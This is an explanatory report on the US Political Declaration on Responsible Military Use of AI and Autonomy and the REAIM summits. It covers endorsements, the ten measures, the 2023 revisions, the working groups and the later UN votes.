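# The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and the REAIM Summits

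## What is the Political Declaration, and who has endorsed it?

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a two-page, legally non-binding text in which governments promise to follow good practices when their armed forces develop and use AI. The United States wrote it, launched it on 16 February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. By mid-2026 the United States had suspended its work on the declaration. People often confuse it with the outcome documents of the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in 2023, because American officials launched the declaration at the first summit. The governments at that summit agreed on a different document, the Call to Action. Later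 summits in Seoul and A Coruña produced the Blueprint for Action and the Pathways to Action. A state can endorse one of these documents without endorsing the declaration, as China did in 2023.

The November 2023 version of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures, from legal reviews to the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. According to Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, it neither changes states' existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon adviser who worked on the text, and the article openly promotes it, but nobody disputes this point. Endorsing the declaration is a public political commitment that parliaments do not ratify and courts do not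 enforce, so a government that breaks it risks little beyond its reputation. Steene and Jenks credit the declaration to officials in the Defense and State Departments, along with unnamed "allies and partners".

### Military AI and the law that already applies

The declaration applies to "military AI capabilities", a term that covers far more than weapons. Steene and Jenks list decision aids for commanders, payroll and accounting software, systems for recruiting and promoting personnel, and tools that combine intelligence from many sources.

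Before 2023, diplomats mostly debated a much narrower subject, autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Palayer and Bruun (2025) date the wider discussion of targeting, planning and intelligence analysis to that year in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. There is disagreement about whether armies already field autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) notes that some analysts count Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area searching for a target and that its manufacturer describes as fully autonomous.

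International humanitarian law, the binding law of armed conflict, requires every army to distinguish civilians from combatants and to refrain from attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Its fundamental principles are customary law, so they bind all states regardless of which treaties they have joined, and they apply when armies use AI. Governments disagree about whether these rules are enough for machines that select their own targets.

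They have had that dispute mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and in 2016 the treaty's members set up a group of governmental experts to take over. The group decides by consensus, so any one state can block a result. In 2019 the members did agree on guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force.

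After that the talks stalled. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes a group that could not agree on what "lethal autonomous weapons systems" were, or on whether it was working towards a treaty or a non-binding text. A clear majority of states wanted a treaty, but the United States did not. In May 2023 it and six allies proposed draft articles. Although these were assembled from conclusions the group had accepted in earlier years, they failed, as did proposals from other states and the chair. The session ended with four sets of non-binding conclusions about existing law. By then some governments and campaigners were looking for another venue, as earlier coalitions had done to ban landmines and cluster munitions. In July the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty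 by 2026.

### Why the United States preferred good practice to new law

The American delegation to the CCW argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also argues that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by striking more accurately. Opponents of a ban add that such weapons could keep working where the enemy has cut communications, which would be a military advantage. If the law is already adequate, armies instead need practical knowledge, such as how to test a system, who should approve it and what its operator must understand. Governments can provide this by agreeing on common practices, which they can revise faster than a treaty as the technology changes.

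The United States could also base the declaration on its existing policies. The Pentagon had published an AI strategy in 2018 and five ethical principles in 2020, and NATO had adopted very similar principles in 2021. On 25 January 2023, three weeks before the Hague summit, the Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Steene and Jenks trace the declaration's measure on unintended bias directly to one of the 2020 principles, and its measure on senior oversight has a counterpart in the directive's reviews. Since the United States had already largely adopted the declaration's measures, it gained by having other militaries promise to follow them.

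A declaration could also cover all military AI and start with whichever states were willing to join. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover software that recommends targets to a human officer, and it would need the agreement of Russia, which opposes a ban too.

Treaty supporters object to this convenience because a non-binding text implies that existing law is enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots attacked the declaration on those grounds. Javadi and Onderco (2024), in *What does global military AI governance need?*, have a different suspicion, that Washington wanted a coalition against China. Their evidence, export controls on advanced chips and American strategy papers about competition with Beijing, is mostly circumstantial. American officials presented the group as open to all, as Paul Dean, a senior arms control official, did when asked about China in the U.S. State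 Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). But Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, praised the declaration that autumn because American values "set us apart from our strategic competitors", as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use* (2024) reported. Javadi and Onderco have some basis for inferring this motive, though they probably overstate it.

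### The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries held the first REAIM summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Some 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), and firms had a space to show their products. The hosts did not invite Russia, which had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year earlier. Ukraine did not attend either, according to TechSpot, and Iran later complained that it had been left out.

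Governments agreed the Call to Action on the second day. The usual count is 57 governments, including the United States, China and the other permanent members of the UN Security Council except Russia. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gave that number a month later. The Dutch foreign minister had claimed more than 60 in his closing address (Hoekstra (2023), *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*), and the first news reports repeated his figure. The count of 57 is safer because it is later and more exact. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it.

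The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) is milder than the declaration. Its nine actions centre on dialogue and the exchange of knowledge. It invites companies, academics and campaigners into the discussion and stresses that developing countries should share in the technology's benefits. It also encourages states to write their own national strategies, whereas the declaration sets out what such strategies should require militaries to do.

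That same day Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, presented the declaration. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," she said, in a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2023). She explained the urgency by saying that military uses of AI would "undoubtedly change in the coming years" and that states had to build norms that allowed for this, according to Corder's *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*. China, which had just endorsed the Call to Action, recommended working through the United Nations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

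Javadi and Onderco write that the launch surprised the summit's organisers, and that the Call to Action omits the declaration to keep the two documents at a distance and retain China's endorsement. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the hosts did not expect the American text, the Call to Action, which diplomats had negotiated beforehand, could hardly have mentioned it, and the omission needs no further explanation.

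For months, no state publicly accepted Jenkins's invitation. The *American Journal of International Law* note recorded that, as of 30 October 2023, Washington had announced no endorsing states. Palayer and Bruun attribute the revision of the text to this limited support.

### Counting the endorsing states

On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for a speech on AI, announced the first group of endorsing states. Steene and Jenks put the number at 32, while Fox Business, in *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*, reports that she named 31. The higher figure almost certainly includes the United States itself, and the same ambiguity affects every later count.

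The U.S. State Department's statement of 13 November, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), lists 45 endorsing governments besides the United States, for a total of 46. Nine days later, a Pentagon news article by Vergun (2023), *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, gave the total as 47, citing the State Department. Either another state endorsed the declaration in between or one of the counts is wrong.

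In January 2024 the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz gave a clearer figure of 51 "including the United States", according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration* (2024). Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) puts the number at 54 by the first meeting of endorsing states that March. In one briefing, Dean spoke both of "we and now 54 partners", which leaves the United States out of the 54, and of 54 endorsing states, which seems to include it. The second reading fits Horowitz's way of counting better, but that doesn't prove it is correct.

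Hicks's count of "almost 60 nations", which also includes the United States, dates from late October 2024. The Congressional Research Service gives approximately 60 for November. The last exact total is 58 at the end of December 2024, which Palayer and Bruun take from the State Department's page. They do not specify whether it includes the United States, but Hicks's wording suggests that it does. The administration that had recruited these states left office in January 2025. In October 2025, the next administration called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025).

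### Who joined and who stayed out

Of the 45 governments that had joined the United States in endorsing the Declaration by November 2023, 36 were in Europe or on its edge, counting Türkiye, Cyprus, Georgia and Armenia. The others were Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, and four African states: Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. Poland was the only European Union member missing, and it had joined by January 2024, when Javadi and Onderco counted every EU member as an endorser. The November list included no Latin American or Caribbean state, but CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) includes the Dominican Republic among the signatories. By spring 2024, Bahrain had also joined, and Dean could claim at least one endorser from every UN regional group.

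The endorsing states differ widely in military power, so their number is a poor measure of how much of the world's military AI the declaration covers. They include most of America's treaty allies and, as Wang pointed out in the *South China Morning Post*, several leading countries in AI development, among them Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. They also include San Marino, and Iceland, which has no army. Only three of the world's nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed the declaration: the United States, Britain and France.

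China, Russia, India and Israel are absent from the November 2023 list. A year later, the Congressional Research Service still singled out China and Russia as non-endorsers. It is less clear whether India and Israel stayed out, because about a dozen states joined after the list came out and the later totals don't include names. Israel's absence from the list is notable given the Harpy, which it has reportedly exported to China and India, as well as to South Korea and Türkiye, which both endorsed the declaration.

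Attitudes to a treaty explain part of this pattern. The Congressional Research Service names 11 states that oppose a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, and eight of them, counting the United States, had endorsed the declaration by 13 November 2023. Of the 29 governments it records as supporting a ban, only Austria and Morocco had done so. Many of the other 27 are Latin American, and governments from that region had met in Costa Rica one week after the Hague summit and called for a binding instrument. Austria has led the push for a treaty at the United Nations and, like Ireland, declined to endorse the REAIM Call to Action. Yet it joined the American declaration within days of the first announcement, evidently because it did not think endorsing good practice meant giving up on a treaty.

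## What does the declaration ask of states, and what changed in November 2023?

The November text begins with general principles. Military AI should be ethical and responsible, its use must comply with international law, and armed forces must remain accountable for it through "a responsible human chain of command and control". Ten measures follow, lettered A to J, and each begins "States should". Under measure A, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. In March 2024 the endorsing states divided the other nine measures among working groups. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) lists the groups' subjects, which follow the order of the letters: oversight covers B to D, accountability E to G, and assurance H to J.

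Most of the measures contain a qualifier such as "appropriate" or "relevant", which the declaration does not define. The best guide to these words is the commentary by Steene, who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army who did not. It is good evidence of what the American drafters meant, but other endorsing governments are free to read the words differently.

### Oversight: law, senior officials and bias

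Under measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that their forces use AI in line with their obligations under international law. In a legal review, lawyers check whether the law permits the use of a new weapon or system. Reviews are only an example, and Steene and Jenks suggest others, such as training troops in the law of armed conflict or giving them a way to report violations. States should also "consider" how AI could help to protect civilians, which they could do without taking any action. Steene and Jenks take this part of the measure to mean protection beyond what the law already demands.

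Under Measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. The measure does not cover their use. Steene and Jenks explain that other measures do: B through the law, E through the care that personnel take, and G through training. This division is reasonable because ministers and generals at headquarters do not direct every operation, but it means that no measure specifically requires senior officials to examine how a system has performed in combat.

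Under Measure D, states should take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". The measure covers only "unintended" bias because armies want some biases. In Steene and Jenks's example, software that screens officers for promotion might deliberately favour air defence specialists or people with language skills. The measure is meant to reduce unintended biases, including those based on race, religion and sex. The drafters wrote "minimize" because they thought nobody could eliminate unintended bias.

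### Accountability: care, audits and automation bias

Under measure E, "relevant personnel" should exercise appropriate care in developing, deploying and using AI. The word "relevant" is there because different people do each of these jobs. To illustrate what care means, Steene and Jenks cite a 2022 Pentagon strategy that calls for considering risks from the start of an AI project while still developing AI as fast as the department needs.

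Measure F requires methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that a state's "relevant defense personnel" can understand and audit. Steene and Jenks state that it gives no access to anyone outside a state's defence establishment. They give no reason, though military secrecy is the obvious one. Parliaments, courts and allies therefore get access only if national law grants it.

Under measure G, states should train the people who use an AI system, or approve its use, well enough to understand what it can and cannot do. One aim is to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. Steene and Jenks argue that an operator who knows a system's limits is less likely to show this bias.

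### Assurance: defined uses, testing and safeguards

Measure H requires "explicit, well-defined uses" and a design that fits them. Steene and Jenks argue that the vaguer a system's purpose, the more likely it is to produce unintended results. A defined use also gives testers something to test against. Mallory Stewart, then the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control, told Breaking Defense that this "sounds very basic" but is easy to get wrong. She pointed to lawyers whom courts had fined for filing ChatGPT-written briefs that cited invented cases. Her example suggests that a general-purpose language model fits the measure awkwardly, because it has no single use and an army would have to define each one separately.

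States should test a system within its defined uses and throughout its life (measure I). If the system keeps learning after deployment, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. Steene and Jenks expect testing to be more rigorous the more harm a failure could cause, so payroll software would need much less rigorous testing than a missile.

Measure J calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". These safeguards can be automated. Steene and Jenks give the example of AI-enabled self-destruct systems on space-launch vehicles, which react faster than human monitors could.

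### The six commitments

After the measures the verb changes from "should" to "will". In the U.S. State Department text, endorsing states promise to:

- implement the measures;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation;
- support other efforts to keep military AI lawful and responsible;
- continue discussions with one another;
- promote the measures in practice, and refine them or add new ones;
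- engage other countries, "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere.

Only the second commitment would help an outsider check what a state has done. It has no deadline or reporting format, and no body receives the information, so each government decides what is appropriate to release. A government could publish a one-page policy and plausibly claim to have kept its promise. A more useful release might resemble the Pentagon's online Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of public materials for putting AI principles into practice. According to Breaking Defense, the toolkit's chief architect, Matthew Kuan Johnson, said the aim was to get from principles to benchmarks and tests "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles".

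The proviso in the last commitment protects endorsing states that, like Austria, also want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### American and NATO sources

In a statement published by Joint Base San Antonio, Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, said that the declaration "builds on" the department's ethical principles and its policies on autonomy. The wording supports this, as six of the ten measures closely follow the five AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and that its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center set out in *A Closer Look*. Measure E comes from the "responsible" principle, which includes the words "judgment and care". Measure D comes from "equitable", F from "traceable", and J from "governable". Measures H and I both come from "reliable", which covers defined uses and testing.

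NATO lists its six principles of 2021 as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Only lawfulness has no separate American counterpart. It corresponds to measure B of the declaration but is broader. According to the text reproduced by Security Affairs, the NATO principle refers to both human rights law and humanitarian law, whereas the declaration specifies only humanitarian law and otherwise refers to international law in general.

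Measures C and G are closest to Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The 2023 version, which a 2026 order called on the Pentagon to rewrite, does not ban any weapon. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it, though one of the under secretaries is different the second time. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. The directive also requires realistic testing, clear procedures for deactivation, and training in a system's limitations. Its rule that changes must not degrade "critical safety features" reappears almost unaltered in measure I.

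The senior review does not apply to weapons that engage only targets selected by an operator, to some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, or to weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for this policy, explained the 2023 update in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). He said outsiders thought the department was "maybe building killer robots in the basement", while some people inside it believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. The update was meant to correct both beliefs. Horowitz saw a "through line" from the directive to the declaration, and measure C looks like a general version of the senior review. The measure covers far more kinds of AI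 than the directive does, but it does not specify which officials must give approval or when.

### From twelve practices to ten measures

The February version contained twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces almost word for word. The revision reduced them to ten by dropping the practice on nuclear weapons and moving the one on continued discussion into the six commitments. Very little was merged, although Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, describes the change as a consolidation. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, a Lawfare article by Michael Depp of the think tank CNAS, is mistaken in reporting that the revision abandoned the promise to continue discussions.

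| February 2023 practice | November 2023 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews and other steps | B | "Effective steps" became "appropriate steps"; new sentence on protecting civilians |
| Human control over nuclear weapons decisions | None | Whole practice gone |
| Senior oversight of high-consequence AI | C | "All" such AI became simply such AI |
| Adopt, publish and implement principles | A | No duty to publish |
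| Appropriate care, including human judgment | E | No mention of "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Minimize unintended bias | D | "Deliberate" steps became "proactive" steps |
| Auditable methods, data and documentation | F | Transparency added; only defence personnel need access |
| Training | G | Automation bias added |
| Explicit, well-defined uses | H | None |
| Testing throughout the life cycle | I | Monitoring of self-learning systems became an example |
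| Ability to detect problems and deactivate systems | J | A design requirement became an example of a safeguard |
| Continued discussion, including of exports | Commitments | No mention of exports |

Depp attributes most of the changes to governments negotiating over individual words and sees nearly all of them as either improvements or very minor, which is too generous. The February text required states to build AI systems that operators could disengage or deactivate, but the November text makes this one possible safeguard among others. Depp also praises measure F for adding transparency, but the same revision limited the audience to defence personnel, whereas the February practice had not specified who should be able to conduct an audit. The introduction is also looser, since the U.S. State Department's February text applied the measures "across the life cycle" of a system and the November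 text applies them "at relevant stages" of it.

The change from "deliberate" to "proactive" probably means less than Depp thinks. Depp interprets the new word as a sign that states should correct bias before it shows. But "deliberate" was the Pentagon's word, and NATO's principle on bias already promised "proactive steps", as Steene and Jenks point out. The negotiators may simply have preferred NATO's wording to the Pentagon's.

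Steene and Jenks, Kahn, and Depp do not explain why human judgment, the publication of principles and the discussion of exports were dropped. Publication may have seemed unnecessary once measure A referred to "these principles", meaning the declaration's own, instead of principles each state would write for itself. The phrase about human judgment came from American policy, and governments in the CCW had argued for years over whether to prefer "meaningful human control". Leaving out both phrases would have avoided that argument. These explanations are guesses, and there is even less evidence about why the discussion of exports was dropped.

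### Why the nuclear clause disappeared

In February the United States had asked states to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" meant that the clause covered the warnings and intelligence a leader would rely on, as well as the launch order. The language came from nuclear policy. Britain, France and the United States had made the same promise in a July 2022 working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025). Directive 3000.09 does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons, as DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* noted at the time.

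There are two accounts of why the nuclear clause was removed. Su and colleagues, citing a speech by Bonnie Jenkins at the launch of the revised text, report that consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion". Depp writes that many of the endorsing states were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. Depp's account is more informative but less well documented, as it cites no source. The two accounts are compatible. Austria, an early endorser, had been a leading supporter of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it is easy to see why such a government would object to a clause on how to use them responsibly.

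The removal mattered less than it might seem, because the only nuclear-armed states that endorsed the declaration were the three that had already made the promise in 2022. Horowitz confirmed in January 2024 that human involvement in nuclear decisions remained American policy, and invited every other nuclear-armed state to commit to it. The Seoul Blueprint for Action included the removed wording that September, and in November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

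### A hypothetical example: software that recommends targets

Suppose an endorsing state's army buys software to help it choose targets. The software combines drone video with intercepted radio signals and ranks buildings and vehicles by how likely enemy forces are to be using them. It sends the list to a commander, who approves or rejects each strike. This example shows how much work the declaration's measures could involve and how much of it is up to the state.

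In the United States, such software would not need the directive's senior review. A weapon system that points out or prioritises targets counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects which ones to attack, and the directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system. The declaration covers the software whether or not it is part of a weapon system.

Before buying the software, the defence ministry would have to define its use (measure H). Engineers can test a use such as "finding armoured vehicles in open country", but the text does not rule out one as vague as "supporting targeting". The ministry would need to take legal steps, probably including a review, and consider whether the software could also warn of nearby schools or hospitals (B). Senior officials should oversee the purchase and deployment if this is a high-consequence application (C). It plainly is, but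 the state decides whether it qualifies and how senior the officials must be.

Developers would then have to look for unintended bias (D). If they had trained the software on images from one region, it might mistake farm vehicles in another for military ones. This measure would allow a deliberate preference for air defence batteries over supply trucks. Military auditors would need access to the training data and design records (F), so the ministry would be wise to secure that access in its contract with the supplier. Testing should cover the conditions in which the army will use the software, and should continue after updates (I). The declaration sets no maximum error rate, so the state could accept one wrong recommendation in a hundred or one in ten, subject to its obligations under humanitarian law.

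The commander and staff would have to take appropriate care (E) and learn where the software tends to fail and how automation bias works (G). Training may not be enough if fifty recommendations arrive in an hour. The declaration sets no minimum time for each decision and does not require anyone to confirm a target from a second source. The army should also be able to notice when recommendations go wrong and respond, perhaps by taking the software offline (J). But the army decides which warning signs to look for and how to respond.

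The government would need to make only "appropriate information" public. It could describe its testing policy without disclosing the software's error rate or even that the software exists. If it later sold the software abroad, the November text would not require it to discuss how the buyer would apply the measures.

The army might eventually let the software launch strikes without the commander's approval. It would then have an autonomous weapon system, and would need to define and test the new use and answer new legal questions. Humanitarian law and the general requirement of a responsible human chain of command would still apply, but none of the ten measures would forbid the change. The February text would not have forbidden it either, though the army would have had to decide what level of human judgment was appropriate.

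## What did the endorsing states do together, and did the United States stay involved?

The endorsing states promised to compare how they apply the declaration. Its practical value depends partly on those comparisons because it leaves so much to each government. The states held one plenary, in March 2024, and set up three working groups. There is no public report from those groups and no public record of the second plenary planned for 2025. By July 2026 the United States had "suspended its efforts" on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, but it has not publicly withdrawn its endorsement.

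### The College Park plenary

The endorsing states met on 19 and 20 March 2024 in College Park, Maryland, GovConExec reported. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump. Forty-six of the 54 endorsing states attended, including the United States, and the other 14 countries came as observers. The number of endorsing states grew by only about four in the following year, so most of the observers cannot have endorsed the declaration in that time.

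Madeline Mortelmans, then the Pentagon's acting assistant secretary for strategy, told Breaking Defense after the meeting that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper" and that the work aimed to build states' ability to meet its standards. She added that the United States could learn from others, such as Ukraine, which had used AI and autonomy in combat. The agenda still drew heavily on the Pentagon's practice, including its ethical principles and its Responsible AI Toolkit.

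Only governments attended the meeting, and they spoke in private. Mallory Stewart, who opened it for the State Department, saw this as the main difference from the REAIM summits, where campaigners and other outsiders take part, and from the United Nations, which brings together every country on every issue. Privacy probably lets officials discuss a failed test or a badly written contract more frankly, but it also leaves outsiders with very little evidence for judging what the meetings achieved.

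The participants picked five countries to lead a year of work in three groups:

- **Assurance** (defined uses, testing and safeguards), under the United States and Bahrain. Mortelmans said the Pentagon felt it had "particular comparative advantage" here.
- **Accountability** (care, auditing and training), under Canada and Portugal.
- **Oversight** (law, senior officials and bias), under Austria alone at first.

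The groups were to gather feedback for the 2025 plenary. Their leaders included countries outside NATO, and Austria, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, led the group that dealt with law.

### What the working groups produced

The evidence that the groups did any work is thin and comes from the participants. The most specific account is Austria's April 2025 reply to the UN secretary-general, included in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Austria described itself as co-chair of the oversight group with Germany, which must have joined after the plenary, and reported that the two had been "facilitating the sharing of best practices". An undated UN Web TV listing for a side event about the declaration also mentions expert exchanges and capacity-building, but it is promotional and includes no results.

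Canada, which co-led the accountability group, answered the same UN request without mentioning the declaration or the group. Its reply is only two pages long and quite general, so the omission doesn't prove that the group was idle. But a reply to governments about responsible military AI would have been an obvious place to report a success. The oversight group probably exchanged national policies. Nothing public suggests that any of the groups agreed on a common test method, a model legal review or a training syllabus.

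The second plenary almost certainly did not happen. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, from February 2026, mentions one plenary and the creation of the working groups, and reports that the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025.

### The Seoul Blueprint for Action

While the groups were starting work, the United States also took part in the second REAIM summit, in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Nearly 100 countries were involved, including China and Ukraine, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reported that 61 countries endorsed the outcome document.

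That document, the Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), has 20 paragraphs. The earlier Hague Call to Action was mostly about dialogue. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, considers the Blueprint's points on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, legal reviews, and rules for data potentially important for developing norms. On data, states agreed only that they needed to discuss further how armed forces collect, store, exchange and delete the information their systems depend on. The Blueprint also identifies uses that could deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, decision aids for combat, and cyber and information operations.

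South Korean officials acknowledged that much of this overlapped with the American declaration, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*. The Blueprint is broader in some respects. It refers to human rights law, which the declaration doesn't name, and to measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", a subject the United States had dropped from the declaration in November 2023. But its commitments are weaker. Governments "acknowledge" its main principles and "encourage" legal reviews, but "commit" only to more dialogue and cooperation on capacity-building.

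Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint calls it "especially crucial" to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. A nearly identical clause had disappeared from the declaration ten months earlier. The negotiators added that this was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The addition addresses the concern about legitimising nuclear weapons that Michael Depp had reported, and Austria was able to endorse the Blueprint.

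China did not endorse the Seoul text. Just Security gives the nuclear wording as China's main reason. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that China did not object to the basic idea. The Seoul text is broader than that affirmation because it includes the word "informing", and China may have objected to the extra breadth.

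### The American vote at the United Nations

After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly. The United States was one of 22 sponsors of their draft resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), and voted for it. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons.

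Donald Trump was president by the time the United States sent its own views. The American reply is undated, but it almost certainly arrived after 11 April 2025, because it is missing from the UN report, which reproduces the replies received by that date. In it, the United States called its policy the "gold standard", warned against "vague new standards" such as meaningful human control, and described a new regulatory process under the UN as "inappropriate". It also presented the declaration as a forum that it had created and that 58 states had joined as of March 2025. The new administration had therefore not disowned the declaration, and was offering it as an example of what governments should do instead of writing new rules.

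The secretary-general's report recommended that states take steps towards a dedicated UN process. In response, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a second resolution to convene three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. A General Assembly committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China voted yes. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, according to Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook.

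The United States did give reasons for this vote. Its *Explanation of vote* promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over AI and American "warfighters", and that deciding AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. These objections concern what might come later, since the resolution itself only arranged a meeting. The delegation was right that the sponsors wanted the talks to lead to further action, but centralised control over any country's armed forces was much less likely, especially since General Assembly resolutions on such matters don't bind its members.

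The United States also voted against a separate resolution demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The General Assembly passed it by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations. This vote is weaker evidence of a change in American policy, because Britain and France also opposed the resolution, despite their own 2022 promise.

The delegation's statement ended by welcoming engagement "outside the UN". The declaration and the REAIM summits were both outside the UN, so these stated reasons did not require the United States to give up either.

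### A Coruña, February 2026

The organisers had planned the third REAIM summit for September 2025 but postponed it to 4 and 5 February 2026. The United States and China both sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. Neither endorsed the outcome document, the Pathways to Action. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) put the number at 40. An undated list published by the host, *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), has 45 names, well short of the 61 in Seoul.

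The Pathways, as REAIM published them, are more practical than either of the earlier summit documents. They recommend:

- risk assessments before armed forces deploy a system, with regular updates;
- a period of structured training before operators use it;
- audit trails and a way to report incidents;
- a senior official in each country, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate the work;
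- voluntary confidence-building measures between states, including visits and arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

Much of this resembles what the declaration's working groups were supposed to work out, but the text no longer mentions the declaration, which the Blueprint had acknowledged by name. It also has no clause on nuclear weapons. RSIS attributes that omission to nuclear-armed states that don't want conditions on their arsenals, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the United States had accepted such a clause in Seoul. Dropping the wording that China had reportedly objected to did not win China's endorsement.

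Many other governments held back. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told reporters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates instead said that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments wary of signing any joint statement. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which states want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to accept them.

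Spain's list offers a partial check on these explanations. Five members of the European Union are missing from it: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All five had endorsed the American declaration and are on NATO's eastern flank, but they had also co-sponsored the UN resolution that the United States voted against in December. Either their worries about annoying Washington grew sharply over the winter, when a dispute over Greenland strained the alliance, or they had some difficulty with the text itself.

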